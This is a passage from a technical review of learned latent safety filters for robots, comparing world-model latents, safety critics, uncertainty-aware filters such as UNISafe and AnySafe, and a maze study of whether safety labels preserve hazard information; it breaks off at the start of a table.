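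Agrawal and colleagues repeated the comparison with a different learning algorithm and also ran each safety policy from 250 states in which the car could still avoid the obstacle. The policy that received the true state crashed in 10 runs (4.0%), and the latent policy crashed in 23 (9.2%), although the two critics' balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on safe and on unsafe states) differed by only about one percentage point.

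These results provide little evidence about whether the latent retains a hazard, because the hazard never moves, as on the fixed grid in latent shielding. The latent only has to contain the car's position and heading. The image shows the position, and the sensors measure the heading directly.

In the second task, a detailed simulation, an arm works among cluttered objects that it may touch, push and tilt but not topple. This rule would be hard to write as a minimum distance because contact is allowed. Nakamura and colleagues report that the filter prevented failures and left fewer tasks unfinished than adding penalties to the reward or limiting expected cost did.

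In the third task, a real Franka arm lifts an open bag of Skittles. Pulling the bottom of the bag up too fast makes a spill unavoidable before any candy is visible outside. The filter let a human operator grasp and move the bag freely but corrected movements that would have led to a spill. It didn't interfere with a good policy trained by imitation, made a poorer one safer, and also worked with bag colors and backgrounds absent from the training data. For manipulation, the paper reports 63.6% fewer failures than with an unfiltered policy trained by imitation.

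### When the classifier learns

Nakamura and colleagues trained the classifier together with the world model in simulation, but trained it after the world model on the real arm. The real system used DINO-WM, a world model that predicts the features of DINOv2, a general-purpose image network. DINOv2 was trained without labels and stays frozen, so the spill labels could not have changed its features. The filter worked, so these features and the model's memory of recent steps contained enough information to predict many spills. This is further evidence that a latent can support a useful filter without joint training when the relevant objects are clearly visible.

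The two settings don't show whether joint training helps, because they also differ in the task, the encoder, the world model and the data. The simulated version may not even have been jointly trained in the sense used here. The paper says that the classifier and the world model were trained together, but it writes the classifier's loss as a function of $\mu$ alone, so there could have been a stop-gradient between them. The classifier for the car had only 16 hidden units and took a 544-dimensional latent as input. If its gradient did not reach the encoder, the success of such a small network means that the world model had made the car's position easy to read from the latent without help from the labels. If the gradient did reach the encoder, the labels may have helped.

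### Where the critic's gradient goes

The critic's gradient does not reach the encoder in either setting. Nakamura and colleagues train the critic inside a world model that has already been trained. Agrawal and colleagues, who describe the procedure in more detail, store each imagined transition as a pair of latent vectors with an action and a margin, and the critic's loss then changes only the critic's weights.

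Unlike the classifier, the critic depends on knowing the ball's speed and the block's position before the impact. In these filters, that information has to come from reconstruction, the dynamics loss or the pretraining of an image network. A failure label that reaches the encoder can help indirectly through the dynamics loss, as described above, but training the critic adds none of this information.

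Whether the critic's gradient reaches the encoder in Dreamer depends on the version. In the 2023 paper, Hafner and colleagues state that the world model, the critic and the policy train "without sharing gradients", and SafeDreamer's cost critic follows the same rule. A revision from April 2024 adds a second critic loss, with a weight of 0.3, on replayed experience instead of imagined runs. On replayed sequences, the encoder computes the latents from real observations, so the gradient can reach it unless the code blocks it. It probably does reach the encoder, because the revised paper includes the ablation described in the first section, which stopped the "reward and value prediction gradients" from shaping the latent. That ablation makes sense only if value gradients normally reach the encoder, though this is inferred from its description. The experiment stopped reward and value gradients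 together, so it doesn't show what the value gradient contributes alone.

A safety critic with such a replay loss could train the encoder to represent signs of future failure, which neither SafeDreamer nor these filters attempt. A rough calculation shows how large the incentive could be. Suppose contacts make up 1% of steps, last one step each and are at least ten steps apart. A label that marks the ten steps before each contact is then positive on 10% of steps. Its entropy is 0.325 nats per step, nearly six times the contact label's 0.056, and with a loss weight of 0.3 it would still contribute about 0.1 nats. That contribution is an upper limit, since the observations may not reveal a contact ten steps ahead. The critic would also learn partly from its own earlier estimates, which can be wrong.

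### Setting the constraint at run time

A failure classifier fixes the constraint when the designer trains it. AnySafe lets the user supply an image of what must not happen, such as chocolates lying in a certain part of a table. The encoder turns this image into a latent $z_c$, and the margin becomes

$$\ell(z;z_c)=-\mathrm{sim}(\tilde z,\tilde z_c),$$

where sim is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction. The tilde marks the output of a projector, a small network that Agrawal and colleagues train on top of the frozen latent. The critic receives $z_c$ as an additional input. In training, any image from the world model's data can serve as the constraint, so one critic learns to avoid many different situations.

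The encoder in such a system is trained without information about which constraints users will choose, so it has to keep every feature that could separate a forbidden image from an acceptable one. Similar latent vectors must also represent similar danger, and without the projector they did not. The results below are for the simulated car. The reported precision implies that about 78% of the test states were in the positive class, so that class must be the safe one, and the false positive rate is the share of unsafe states that the critic accepted. The "Safe runs" column shows how often the fallback policy kept the car out of the failure set.

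| Filter by Agrawal and colleagues | Unsafe states accepted | Balanced accuracy | Safe runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| True state, any constraint | 5.0% | 0.964 | 98.8% |
| AnySafe | 8.2% | 0.942 | 92.4% |
| AnySafe without the projector | 48.0% | 0.755 | 83.6% |
| AnySafe, critic receives only projected latents | 11.3% | 0.899 | 50.4% |

Without the projector, the critic accepted almost half of the unsafe states. The latent still contained the car's position, since the two-layer projector recovers it from the same frozen latent. But cosine similarity over all 544 numbers also depends on everything else in the latent, so a low similarity didn't reliably mean that the car was far from the forbidden place. The world model's training data had no failure labels, so the model didn't need joint training with such labels to retain the car's position.

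The last row is more relevant to retention. The standard version uses the projected latents only to define the margin and gives the critic the original latent. When Agrawal and colleagues gave the critic only the projected latents, the share of safe runs fell from 92.4% to 50.4%. They had trained the projector to predict how close two car positions are, which doesn't depend on heading. They conclude that the projection omitted information such as the car's angle. A car driving toward the forbidden place and one driving away from it then have nearly the same projected latents, so the fallback policy lacks the information needed to determine which way to turn.

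This is the clearest example so far of a representation that fits its safety signal but loses information a filter needs, even though the signal measured distance and so was richer than a violation label. However, the projector had no reconstruction loss, which might have preserved the heading, so an encoder trained jointly on images and labels would probably lose less. Agrawal and colleagues also didn't probe the projected latents to confirm that the heading was missing.

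The projector also limits what users can ask for. The real arm sweeps small objects across a table, and its projector is trained on 300 labeled runs, with similarity scores based on the objects' positions in the image. A user might supply a picture of a broken glass to mean that nothing should break, but a projector trained this way would mainly represent where the glass is.

Agrawal and colleagues use conformal calibration on pairs of held-out images to choose $\delta$, the threshold at which two images count as too similar. In simulation, they defined a pair as similar if the two car positions were less than 0.5 m apart, and set $\delta$ to recognize 99.5% of such pairs. The guarantee covers the detection of a present failure but not the critic. Calibrating the critic would require labels for the states from which failure is unavoidable, which are rarely available outside simulations. They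 do prove that with a perfect critic, the designer can choose the threshold after training, because subtracting $\delta$ from every margin shifts minima, maxima and averages by the same amount and so subtracts $\delta$ from every value. With thresholds calibrated for 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 m, the car's closest approach under the same critic averaged 0.38, 0.48 and 0.57 m.

On the real arm, Agrawal and colleagues replayed 30 recorded sweeps that would have brought the objects close to the forbidden region. With AnySafe, the objects were too close in fewer than 2% of the states. The researchers also trained three ordinary latent safety filters, each for one region of the table. When the constraint image showed objects between two of these regions, AnySafe detected the danger, but none of the three filters did.

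Interpolation of this kind depends on varied training data. When Agrawal and colleagues trained the critic for the simulated car on only nine typical constraints and matched each new image to the nearest of them, balanced accuracy fell from 0.942 to 0.845. They also note that AnySafe can adapt only to images in the world model's training data, so a user can't forbid a new kind of accident unless that data includes images of it.

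## Failures that the training data do not contain

A world model trained without examples of a failure may predict a safe outcome in its place. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) demonstrates this with the simulated car from the last section. The car must avoid a gray circle and a purple rectangle, but the training data contain no examples of it entering the rectangle. When the world model predicts the result of driving into the rectangle, the car's predicted position suddenly jumps to a safe place elsewhere.

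*Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) describes similar jumps in a much larger model trained on 200 simulated tasks. In Pong, for instance, the ball can teleport back into play after a point. Such errors were most frequent in states with little data, and Hansen and Wang attribute them mainly to gaps in the data, not to the architecture.

### Why the safety head and the critic miss the jump

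After the jump, the imagined latent resembles the latent of a recorded safe scene. The safety head correctly classifies that latent as safe, but it never receives the latent of a car inside the rectangle.

The critic learns from the same imagined latents. Suppose the car is one step from the rectangle and can no longer avoid it. With a margin of 1 outside and $-1$ inside, the safety Bellman equation should give $\min\{1,-1\}=-1$. In the imagined run, the next latent is safe and has a value of 1, so the equation gives $\min\{1,1\}=1$. More training inside the world model can't correct this, because every imagined run has the same error.

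The error can also worsen the response to hazards that the data do contain. Wrongly predicting a safe outcome for a single action is enough to raise the value of a dangerous state, and the fallback policy will then tend to choose that action.

Seo and colleagues train the failure classifier together with the encoder and the dynamics, but joint training does not protect against accidents missing from the data, because they add no labels or gradients.

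### Treating uncertainty as a failure

UNISafe adds four steps to an ordinary latent safety filter so that the filter avoids transitions the world model can't predict reliably.

1. After training the world model, they freeze it and train several small networks to predict the next latent from the present latent and the action. They use ten networks for the car and five for the robot arm. Each starts from different random weights and outputs a Gaussian distribution $p_k$.
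2. They measure how much the $K$ networks disagree:

$$u=H\Big(\frac1K\sum_k p_k\Big)-\frac1K\sum_k H(p_k).$$

Here $H$ is the Rényi entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. If all the networks predict the same wide distribution, the two terms cancel and $u=0$. Therefore $u$ reflects a lack of data and excludes randomness that all the networks predict alike.

3. They set a threshold $\epsilon$ by conformal calibration on held-out runs. For the car, they take from each of 500 runs the uncertainty that only 5% of its steps exceed, and $\epsilon$ is the 476th smallest of these values.
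4. They replace the margin $\ell(z)$ with

$$\tilde\ell(z,u)=\min\{\ell(z),\ \kappa(\epsilon-u)\},\qquad \kappa>0,$$

and train the critic on the new margin. An uncertain transition now counts as a failure.

The jump at the rectangle's edge should have a high $u$, because the networks have no data on what happens there. The critic can then learn to turn the car away, even though the imagined car ends up somewhere safe.

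The calibration runs all resemble the training data, so calibration limits false alarms on familiar runs but doesn't guarantee that the filter will detect unfamiliar ones.

In another test, the car had to stay within 0.6 m of a center line, and none of the 1,000 training runs left this strip. UNISafe accepted 4.9% of the unsafe states. When Seo and colleagues instead flagged latents that were rare in the training data, the filter accepted 43.8%, because the latent after a jump resembles those in the training data. Including the action in this rarity measure reduced this to 12.3%.

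### How many violations are enough

Seo and colleagues tested how much the recorded violations matter, using the round obstacle from the last section. They combined 1,000 safe runs with a varying number of random ones and compared UNISafe with an ordinary latent safety filter. The last two columns give balanced accuracy, where guessing scores 0.50.

| Random runs added | Recorded states in the obstacle | Ordinary filter | UNISafe |
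|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.4% | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| 50 | 1.1% | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 1.9% | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| 500 | 6.7% | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 | 11.3% | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Without recorded violations, the ordinary filter was no better than chance. With 500 random runs, it matched UNISafe, so how well the objection that safety supervision only fits observed violations holds up depends heavily on the number of violations in the data. The obstacle here never moves, however, and a hazard that can appear anywhere would probably need more examples. An agent protected by a working shield records few violations, so its data will look more like the upper rows.

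With 50 random runs, the ordinary filter accepted 30% of unsafe states and UNISafe accepted 5%. From 181 difficult starting positions, with the car pointing at the obstacle, the ordinary filter's fallback policy stayed safe in 63% of runs and UNISafe's in 82%. Over all safe starting positions, the rates were nearly equal (98% for the ordinary filter and 97% for UNISafe).

A region can be unfamiliar without being dangerous. The area outside the car's square map was missing from the data but safe to enter, so Seo and colleagues used the car's true position to switch off the uncertainty penalty there. A real robot usually doesn't have this information.

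More data would help directly. Hansen and Wang adapt their model to new environments with as few as 50 real runs, choosing actions where they expect the model's predictions to be worst. For a safety filter, though, the worst predictions may be about collisions, and the robot would have to cause some collisions to collect that data.

### Blocks and a Jenga tower

In simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one. The world model was trained on 3,000 runs, both safe and unsafe. Across 1,000 trials, the arm failed in 41% without a filter, 30% with the ordinary filter and 20% with UNISafe. UNISafe overrode 38% of the actions, compared to 7% for the ordinary filter, and 8% of its runs timed out, compared to 1%.

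A version that didn't separate disagreement from ordinary randomness failed slightly less often (18%) but timed out in 28% of runs. When the researchers varied the blocks' size, weight and friction, the failure rate was 49% with the ordinary filter and 22% with UNISafe.

The hardware test used a real Jenga tower and 720 recorded runs, 90 of them failures. Seo and colleagues replayed 50 action sequences that had toppled the tower. It fell in 82% of the replays with the ordinary filter and in 8% with UNISafe. The classifier's training data included falling towers, though not most of the ways a tower can fall, so the test doesn't show how UNISafe would handle an entirely new kind of accident.

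### Wrong predictions with low uncertainty

Networks trained on the same data can agree on a wrong prediction. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) tested ensembles with Dreamer's recurrent model on four simulated control tasks. When an imagined run started in an unfamiliar state, disagreement was high at first but soon fell to the usual level as the run drifted toward familiar latents. Meanwhile, the error in the predicted body positions kept growing.

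UNISafe has some protection against this because its critic keeps the worst margin along a run, so one flagged step is enough. But if the drift happens in many small steps, perhaps none of them will cross the threshold.

In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal construct a failure that the ensemble cannot detect. They train a world model on 1,500 runs of the car and then add a slippery zone in which the car moves 1.5 times as fast. The latent and the steering command are as close to the training data as before, so the networks all still predict the old speed. In the published run, UNISafe's uncertainty stayed below the threshold until the car hit an obstacle.

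Another filter, ACoFi, adapts its threshold when the critic's output differs from its training target. It also failed, because the critic and the target came from the same wrong model and so remained consistent with each other.

### Learning from the last prediction error

Cao and Bansal measure the error directly as the distance $e_t=\|z_t-\hat z_t\|$ between the predicted latent $\hat z_t$ and the latent $z_t$ that the encoder computes once the new observation arrives. This distance rose sharply in the slippery zone.

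The filter uses past errors to decide how far to trust the next prediction. It chooses a radius $q_{t+1}$ that would have covered a share $1-\alpha_{t+1}$ of the errors so far. Adaptive conformal inference adjusts this share after every step,

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\lambda(\alpha-\mathrm{err}_t),$$

where $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 if the last error exceeded the radius and 0 otherwise. With their settings, $\alpha=0.2$ and $\lambda=0.05$, a miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.04 and so enlarges the radius. A step without a miss raises it by 0.01. The two balance when one step in five is a miss.

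The filter then searches for the most dangerous latent within this radius of the prediction,

$$\bar V(\hat z_{t+1})=\min_{\|z-\hat z_{t+1}\|\le\min(q_{t+1},\,q_{\max})}V(z),$$

and hands control to the fallback policy if $\bar V$ is too low. The cap $q_{\max}$, which comes from separate calibration runs, keeps the search from reaching latents that correspond to no real scene. The filter also starts with this maximum radius, because it has no errors to learn from yet.

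In the slippery zone, the growing radius triggered the fallback early enough to avoid the crash. In a simulated task, a robot arm had to put a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. Under normal conditions, Cao and Bansal's filter had the fewest failures. When they changed the model's time step or delayed its observations, their filter completed the most tasks, while UNISafe had fewer failures but often stalled.

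A real robot arm had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a trash can. The researchers replayed 20 failed and 20 successful throws under each of three conditions. When the arm jerked the tomato out of the pan, both their filter and UNISafe prevented many of the failures, while the ordinary filter and ACoFi prevented few. When observations were delayed by ten steps, or two thirds of a second, their filter rescued twice as many throws as the best of the others. The training data included 150 failed throws, so this experiment too tests changed conditions rather than an unknown kind of failure.

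The method's theorem guarantees much less than these results show. With the settings used in the vase task, it guarantees with 95% probability that the prediction error exceeds the radius in at most $20+10+17=47\%$ of steps, for a 100-step run that resembles the calibration runs. It doesn't bound the number of accidents.

The method also reacts only after predictions have started to go wrong. In the slippery zone, it had several steps to detect the car's higher speed. It may get no warning before the purple rectangle, because predictions can be accurate right up to the edge. UNISafe is better suited to that case because it evaluates the uncertainty of an action before the car takes it.

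### When the encoder drops the hazard

Neither method is reliable if the encoder has dropped the hazard. Suppose the maze's encoder omits the block, and the training data contain pushes down both blocked and empty corridors. From the same latent, the ball sometimes rolls on and sometimes stops. With enough data, all the networks learn the same spread of outcomes, and UNISafe's formula treats that spread as ordinary randomness and subtracts it.

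The prediction error also rises too late to help, because the ball rolls as predicted until it hits the block. Searching nearby latents for a lower value can make the filter more conservative about walls, but no latent in the search represents the block. With the pole-only encoder described earlier, the error doesn't rise at all, because the predictions stay exact even as the cart leaves the track.

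An encoder can also replace an unfamiliar hazard with a familiar one. In an example from Hansen and Wang, the model reconstructs an unfamiliar maze with the agent and the goal in the right places but with the walls of a maze from the training data. To detect such errors, they decode a predicted latent into an image, encode that image again and measure the distance between the two latents. A latent that represents the wrong maze could still pass this check unchanged if that maze is familiar. Comparing the decoded image with the camera's image would reveal the wrong walls.

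### New positions, new hazards and new appearances

The evidence is strongest for known hazards in new positions, as long as the training data cover those positions. AnySafe, by Agrawal and colleagues, performed about as well with arbitrary forbidden places as a filter trained for a single forbidden place, but its training data included a car driving all over the map.

Results are worse when the layout is new. In *SafeDojo*, an agent with a world model lost almost all of its advantage over one without when obstacles stood farther from the target. Seo and colleagues kept the arrangement of the Jenga tower fixed. They acknowledge that their filter can't reliably protect a tower with a very different arrangement, although it can detect that the arrangement is unfamiliar.

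UNISafe kept the car inside the strip even though its training data contained no violations, which is encouraging for new kinds of hazard. Seo and colleagues also trained a filter for the block task on 1,500 successful runs alone. It failed in 28% of trials, about as often as the ordinary filter that had learned from recorded failures (30%). Both results come from avoiding whatever is unfamiliar, so they don't show that a safety head can recognize a new hazard.

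*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* tests recognition more directly. A single safety critic receives an instruction such as "avoid the milk box" and reads latents from a pretrained vision-language model instead of a world model. In training, the possible hazards were a milk box, a wine bottle and a black book. The test replaced them with a moka pot, a yellow book and a white box. Each scene contained one forbidden object and one the robot was allowed to touch, and a controller steered the arm toward one of them.

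| Task and objects | Touched the forbidden object | Touched the allowed object |
|---|---|---|
| Placing a block, familiar objects | 26% | 74% |
| Placing a block, new objects | 52% | 60% |
| Wiping a table, familiar objects | 38% | 56% |
| Wiping a table, new objects | 56% | 70% |

In the placing task, the difference between allowed and forbidden objects shrank from 48 to 8 percentage points, so the critic barely distinguished them. In the wiping task, it shrank only from 18 to 14 points, but the filter protected both objects less. The pretraining data probably included moka pots, and the rule was still to avoid touching an object. A harder test would be to train the critic on collisions and then test whether it prevents spills.

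A general vision-language model could in principle supply labels for accidents that nobody has recorded. The same paper tested eleven such models on 500 simulated scenes, half of them failures. The most accurate, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, detected only 56.4% of the failures but classified 95.2% of the other scenes correctly.

Changes in appearance can be easier to handle. In a task where the critic guided the arm to blocks in a given order, the arm grasped only correct blocks in 80% of runs with three familiar colors and in 82% when two colors were new. With four blocks, however, the rate fell from 64% to 44%. When two of the three cubes were replaced with cylinders in new colors, the rate was 72%.

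In the Jenga task, UNISafe still blocked a dangerous push after the target block had changed color, and its uncertainty stayed below the threshold. When the scene looked very different from the training data, even the fallback action was too uncertain, and the robot stopped. Seo and colleagues report these as individual examples and give no failure rate for recolored towers.

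## A maze with a movable block: three ways to use safety labels compared

The filters in the last section failed because the training data did not contain the accident in question. The maze that Mootz and colleagues simulate avoids this problem. The block stood in each of its seven possible places in roughly 230 of the 1,600 training runs, and the camera showed it every time. If a filter still fails to account for the block, information about it must have been lost when the image was encoded into the latent, so the maze is a good test of whether safety labels prevent that loss.

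### One maze, three latents

The maze is a U-shaped corridor of seven cells. The encoder receives the current and previous camera images, each 64 by 64 pixels, and the ball's position and velocity. An action consists of five consecutive pushes. If the filter rejects an action, the ball brakes instead.

Mootz and colleagues recorded 3,000 runs of 60 random actions each. Of the actions, 16.8% were hazards, meaning the ball hit a wall or the block before the brake had stopped it. They used 1,600 runs for training, 400 for choosing settings, 600 for calibration and 400 for testing. They generated the calibration and test runs only after finalizing all the models.

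The first design is a post-hoc classifier. It uses the 192-number planner latent from the world model of Toso and colleagues, the JEPA described earlier that also learns to reconstruct the actions (an inverse-dynamics loss). This latent was trained without safety labels.

The second design, joint training, uses the same world model but adds a network that predicts the safety label from the latent and the action. The total loss includes this network's cross-entropy loss with a weight of one.

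For the third design, Mootz and colleagues left the world model unchanged and trained a separate convolutional encoder for the filter. Its safety latent has only 20 numbers. Sixteen come from the images, and the other four are the ball's position and velocity.

The planner always uses the first latent, so only the filter changes. For a fair comparison, Mootz and colleagues trained the same small classifier on each latent and used conformal calibration to set each threshold so that the filter accepts at most 2% of hazards. All three filters then miss about the same number of hazards but differ in how many safe actions they reject.

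### Overlap

A trained classifier can refuse safe actions because the latent lacks information or because the classifier is poor, so Mootz and colleagues wanted a measure that needs no classifier. Two camera images practically never produce exactly the same 192 numbers, so instead of looking for states that share a latent (the fibers described earlier), the researchers grouped similar latents into 100 clusters and similar pushes into nine bins. Each combination of a cluster and a bin is a cell, which gives 900 cells with an average of about 107 training actions each.

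Now take a filter that makes one decision per cell. If cell $j$ holds $a_j$ safe actions and $b_j$ hazards, the overlap is the share of safe actions whose cell also holds at least one hazard:

$$D_0=\frac{\sum_{j:\,b_j\ge1}a_j}{\sum_j a_j}.$$

The overlap is the smallest share of safe actions that such a filter can reject without accepting a recorded hazard. The filter has to reject every cell with $b_j\ge1$, which also rejects all $a_j$ safe actions in that cell, so the number of safe actions it rejects is at least the sum in the numerator. It doesn't have to reject any more, because the remaining cells contain no recorded hazards and it can accept them all.

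An invented example with 100 safe actions and 20 hazards shows how this works.

| Cell | Safe actions | Hazards |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 1 |
| C | 15 | 9 |
| D | 5 | 10 |

Cells B, C and D each contain at least one hazard, so the overlap is $(30+15+5)/100=0.50$. Suppose cell C holds pushes toward a place where the block sometimes stands, and 14 of its 15 safe actions come from runs when that place was empty. An encoder that represents the block would split C into one cell with 14 safe actions and no hazards, and another with one safe action and nine hazards. The overlap would fall to $(30+1+5)/100=0.36$.

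Cell B shows a weakness of the measure. A single hazard there adds 30 percentage points. A filter that accepted B would refuse only 20% of the safe actions and miss one hazard in 20.

The overlap also depends on the number of cells. It is 1 with a single cell and 0 when every action has its own cell, so overlaps should be compared only at the same number of cells. Clustering also groups latents mainly by whatever varies most among them. If the block's position changes the latent only slightly, scenes with different block positions end up in the same cluster even though the latent encodes the position. The overlap therefore measures how strongly safety information affects the latent, as well as whether it is present.

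A related measure, the fiber defect, could not rank the three latents because, with yes-or-no labels, it equals 1 whenever any fiber contains both safe and unsafe outcomes.

### Results

The table lists the main results as shares between 0 and 1. A block hazard is an action that would have been safe without the block. The scene pairs and the planner test follow.

| | Planner latent (post-hoc) | Jointly trained latent | Safety latent (separate encoder) |
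|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 0.96–0.97 | 0.94–0.96 | 0.44–0.46 |
| Scene pairs that fall into one cell | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.09 |
| Scene pairs that the filter separates | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.86 |
| All hazards accepted | 0.018 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| Block hazards accepted | 0.153 | 0.116 | 0.029 |
| Safe actions refused | 0.302 | 0.318 | 0.161 |
| Goals reached | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.72 |

On the first two latents, almost every safe action shares a cell with a hazard. If hazards were scattered at random, an average cell would hold about 18 of them and the overlap would also be close to 1, so at this resolution the cells of these latents separate safe actions from hazards little better than chance. The safety latent's ranking is the same with 50 or 200 clusters as with 100. In the order of the table, the overlap was 0.97–1.00, 1.00 and 0.52–0.54 with 50 clusters, and 0.84–0.86, 0.78–0.81 and 0.37 with 200.

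The trained classifiers refuse far fewer safe actions than the overlap suggests, because they take the latent itself as input and can give different outputs within a cell. They may also miss 2% of hazards. The refusal rates for the planner latent and the jointly trained latent differ too little to matter. Over 200 random draws of the calibration set, the middle 80% of refusal rates ran from 0.26 to 0.34 for the planner latent, from 0.28 to 0.36 for the jointly trained latent, and from 0.14 to 0.18 for the safety latent.

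All three filters have overall miss rates close to the 2% target, but the filter on the planner latent accepts 15.3% of block hazards. A filter can meet the target on average by catching nearly all wall contacts while missing many collisions with the block, so the overall miss rate alone would make the three filters look equally safe.

### Two scenes that differ only in the block

The most direct test of retention uses scene pairs. Mootz and colleagues simulated the ball with the same position, velocity and action but with the block in two different positions. They kept the cases in which the action was hazardous in one scene and safe in the other, and drew 600 pairs from the 1,794 they found. A filter separates a pair if it refuses the action in the hazardous scene and accepts it in the safe one. The ball's own sensors give identical readings in both scenes, so the filter can succeed only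 if information about the block reaches it through the image.

The filter on the planner latent did not separate the safe action from the unsafe one in any of the 600 pairs. It refused both actions in 484 pairs, each time braking once for a block that wasn't in the way. It accepted both in the other 116, each time letting one action push the ball into the block.

The distances between the latents explain why. Mootz and colleagues divided the typical distance between the two scenes of a pair by the typical distance between hazard scenes from different pairs. The ratio was 0.000012 for the planner latent, 0.011 for the jointly trained latent and 0.88 for the safety latent. The planner latents of the two scenes do differ, but a classifier would have to detect a difference about 80,000 times smaller than the typical distance between hazard scenes from different pairs.

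In joint training, the label gradient made the trace of the block about 900 times larger relative to the rest of the latent. The trace was still only around 1% of the normal distance between scenes, and the classifier could use it in one pair out of ten. A more powerful classifier might separate more pairs. Mootz and colleagues point out that their numbers apply to the classifiers they trained, not the best possible ones. They report no probe for the block's position, which would have shown how much of the trace is readable.

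### Running the planner

In the last experiment, the planner steered the ball to a goal while each filter checked its actions. Each of the 150 episodes had a random start, goal and block position. The block closes the corridor completely, so the goal was reachable in only 109 episodes. An episode ended at the goal, at the first contact or after 60 actions. The first three columns give shares of the 109 episodes with a reachable goal, and the last two give shares of all 150.

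| Filter | Filter braked at least once | Time ran out | Goal reached | Wall contact | Block contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.11 |
| Full true state | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Planner latent | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Jointly trained latent | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Safety latent | 0.57 | 0.22 | 0.72 | 0.06 | 0.01 |

With the safety latent, the ball reached as many goals as it did without a filter and avoided most of the contacts. The other two filters prevented contacts mainly by stopping the ball permanently.

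With the separate encoder, nine of 150 episodes ended in a wall contact, compared with one or two for the planner latent and none for the jointly trained latent. It also had the most contacts of the three designs when walls and block are counted together. Part of the reason is probably that its ball moved more, since a ball that stands still for most of an episode has less chance to hit anything. But the filter on the full state let the ball reach slightly more goals with about half as many wall contacts, so the separate encoder's filter let through some pushes that a better filter would have caught. Block contacts alone were too rare to rank the designs (four or five episodes for the planner latent, one or two for each of the others).

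The 2% guarantee does not cover this experiment, because the planner chooses its actions instead of pushing at random and holds each push for all five steps. Mootz and colleagues leave the extension to planned actions for future work. For this experiment they also switched to the safety-latent classifier they had trained together with the encoder. On the logged data, it rejected 19.4% of safe actions, compared with 16.1% for the other classifier, and separated 79% of scene pairs, compared with 86%, so the change did not obviously favor the separate encoder.

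A separate encoder cannot improve the planner, which still has no information about the block. That hardly matters in this maze, because the ball can never go around the block. In an open room, such a planner might keep pushing toward the same obstacle, with the filter braking each time. A latent that kept information about the block would help the planner find another way. This is the main advantage of joint training, if it can be made to work.

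### Why joint training changed little

Hazards were not rare, so the usual explanation for a weak safety signal does not apply directly. Collisions with the block were much rarer, however. Mootz and colleagues do not report their share, but the results table allows a rough inference. The filter on the planner latent accepted 1.8% of all hazards and 15.3% of block hazards. If block hazards are a share $p$ of all hazards, then the ones it accepted make up $0.153\,p$ of the total, which cannot exceed 0.018. Therefore

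$$p\le\frac{0.018}{0.153}\approx0.12,$$

or about an eighth. This is only approximate, because Mootz and colleagues compute the rates for each episode and then average them.

If that is right, block hazards were at most 2% of all actions, and most of the labels could be predicted from the ball's position, its velocity and the push. If the ball's motion accounts for all the wall contacts, the same calculation as in the earlier 1% example shows that the block accounts for at most 0.09 of the 0.45 nats per action gained from perfect prediction. The encoder could then get four fifths of the reward for predicting the label without using the image.

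The refusal rates at other calibration levels are consistent with this explanation. When Mootz and colleagues allowed the filters to miss 20% of hazards, the three designs refused almost the same share of safe actions (0.041, 0.042 and 0.044). At that level a filter can miss every collision with the block and still meet its target, so keeping information about the block no longer gives it an advantage.

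Still, the scarcity of block hazards can't be the whole explanation, because the separate encoder learned to represent the block from the same labels. Something about the world model must have kept the label gradient from having the same effect there.

One possible explanation is that nothing else in the loss requires the latent to encode the block. The model does not reconstruct images, and the pushes do not move the block, so the model can reconstruct the actions without encoding it. The ball's position and velocity also enter the latent directly, so the image adds little. By the pixel arithmetic given earlier, training with an image decoder would have favored keeping a visible block much more strongly than 0.09 nats of label loss did. The result is therefore weak evidence about Dreamer-style models such as SafeDreamer, which reconstruct images.

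A small controlled study, *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features* (Pendharkar, 2026), supports part of this account. It trained identical encoders with different losses on 12-by-12-pixel images. A patch in one corner switched on and off at random, regardless of the agent's actions, and determined which action earned a reward. When the encoder was trained on latent prediction alone, a linear probe read the patch from the latent with 51% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Adding inverse dynamics gave 52%, and training with reconstruction or reward labels gave 100%. Under the prediction loss, a larger latent did not improve accuracy, even at 1,024 dimensions.

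In that study, joint training reached perfect accuracy with reward labels on 5% of the transitions, and 77% with labels on 2%. This is probably because every label depended on the patch and no other feature could explain the reward, whereas in the maze the ball's position could explain most of the labels. The two experiments suggest that the share of labels that depend on a feature matters more than the number of labels.

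Pendharkar's results also make the maze result puzzling. Latent prediction alone perfectly retained the patch when it stayed constant over time. The block never moves during a run, so by this logic the planner latent should have kept it without any labels. *Learning Invariant Visual Representations for Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models* (Toso, Shadunts and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes such models as too sensitive to slowly changing features such as backgrounds.

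The difference may come from the anti-collapse term in Pendharkar's models, which forced the latents to spread out. An encoder under that pressure needs features that vary between images and are easy to predict, and a stationary object provides them. The maze's world model instead uses Toso and colleagues' inverse-dynamics loss, which only preserves what the actions can affect. With no term rewarding spread, the encoder can leave out the block without penalty. This is a conjecture, since nobody has trained the maze model with both terms and tested it on the scene pairs.

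Mootz and colleagues tried only a weight of one for the label loss. The trace of the block grew 900-fold at that weight, so a weight of 10 or 100 might well have made it usable, though the planner might have performed worse.

### What the refusal rates measure

A comparison with two reference classifiers only partly supports the idea that the safety latent's lower refusal rate comes from containing more information. One classifier received only the ball's position and velocity, while the other received the full true state, including the block's position and the ball's position relative to the block. The table shows the share of safe actions that each filter refused, depending on the share of hazards it was allowed to miss.

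| Input to the classifier | 0.2% missed | 2% missed | 10% missed | 20% missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
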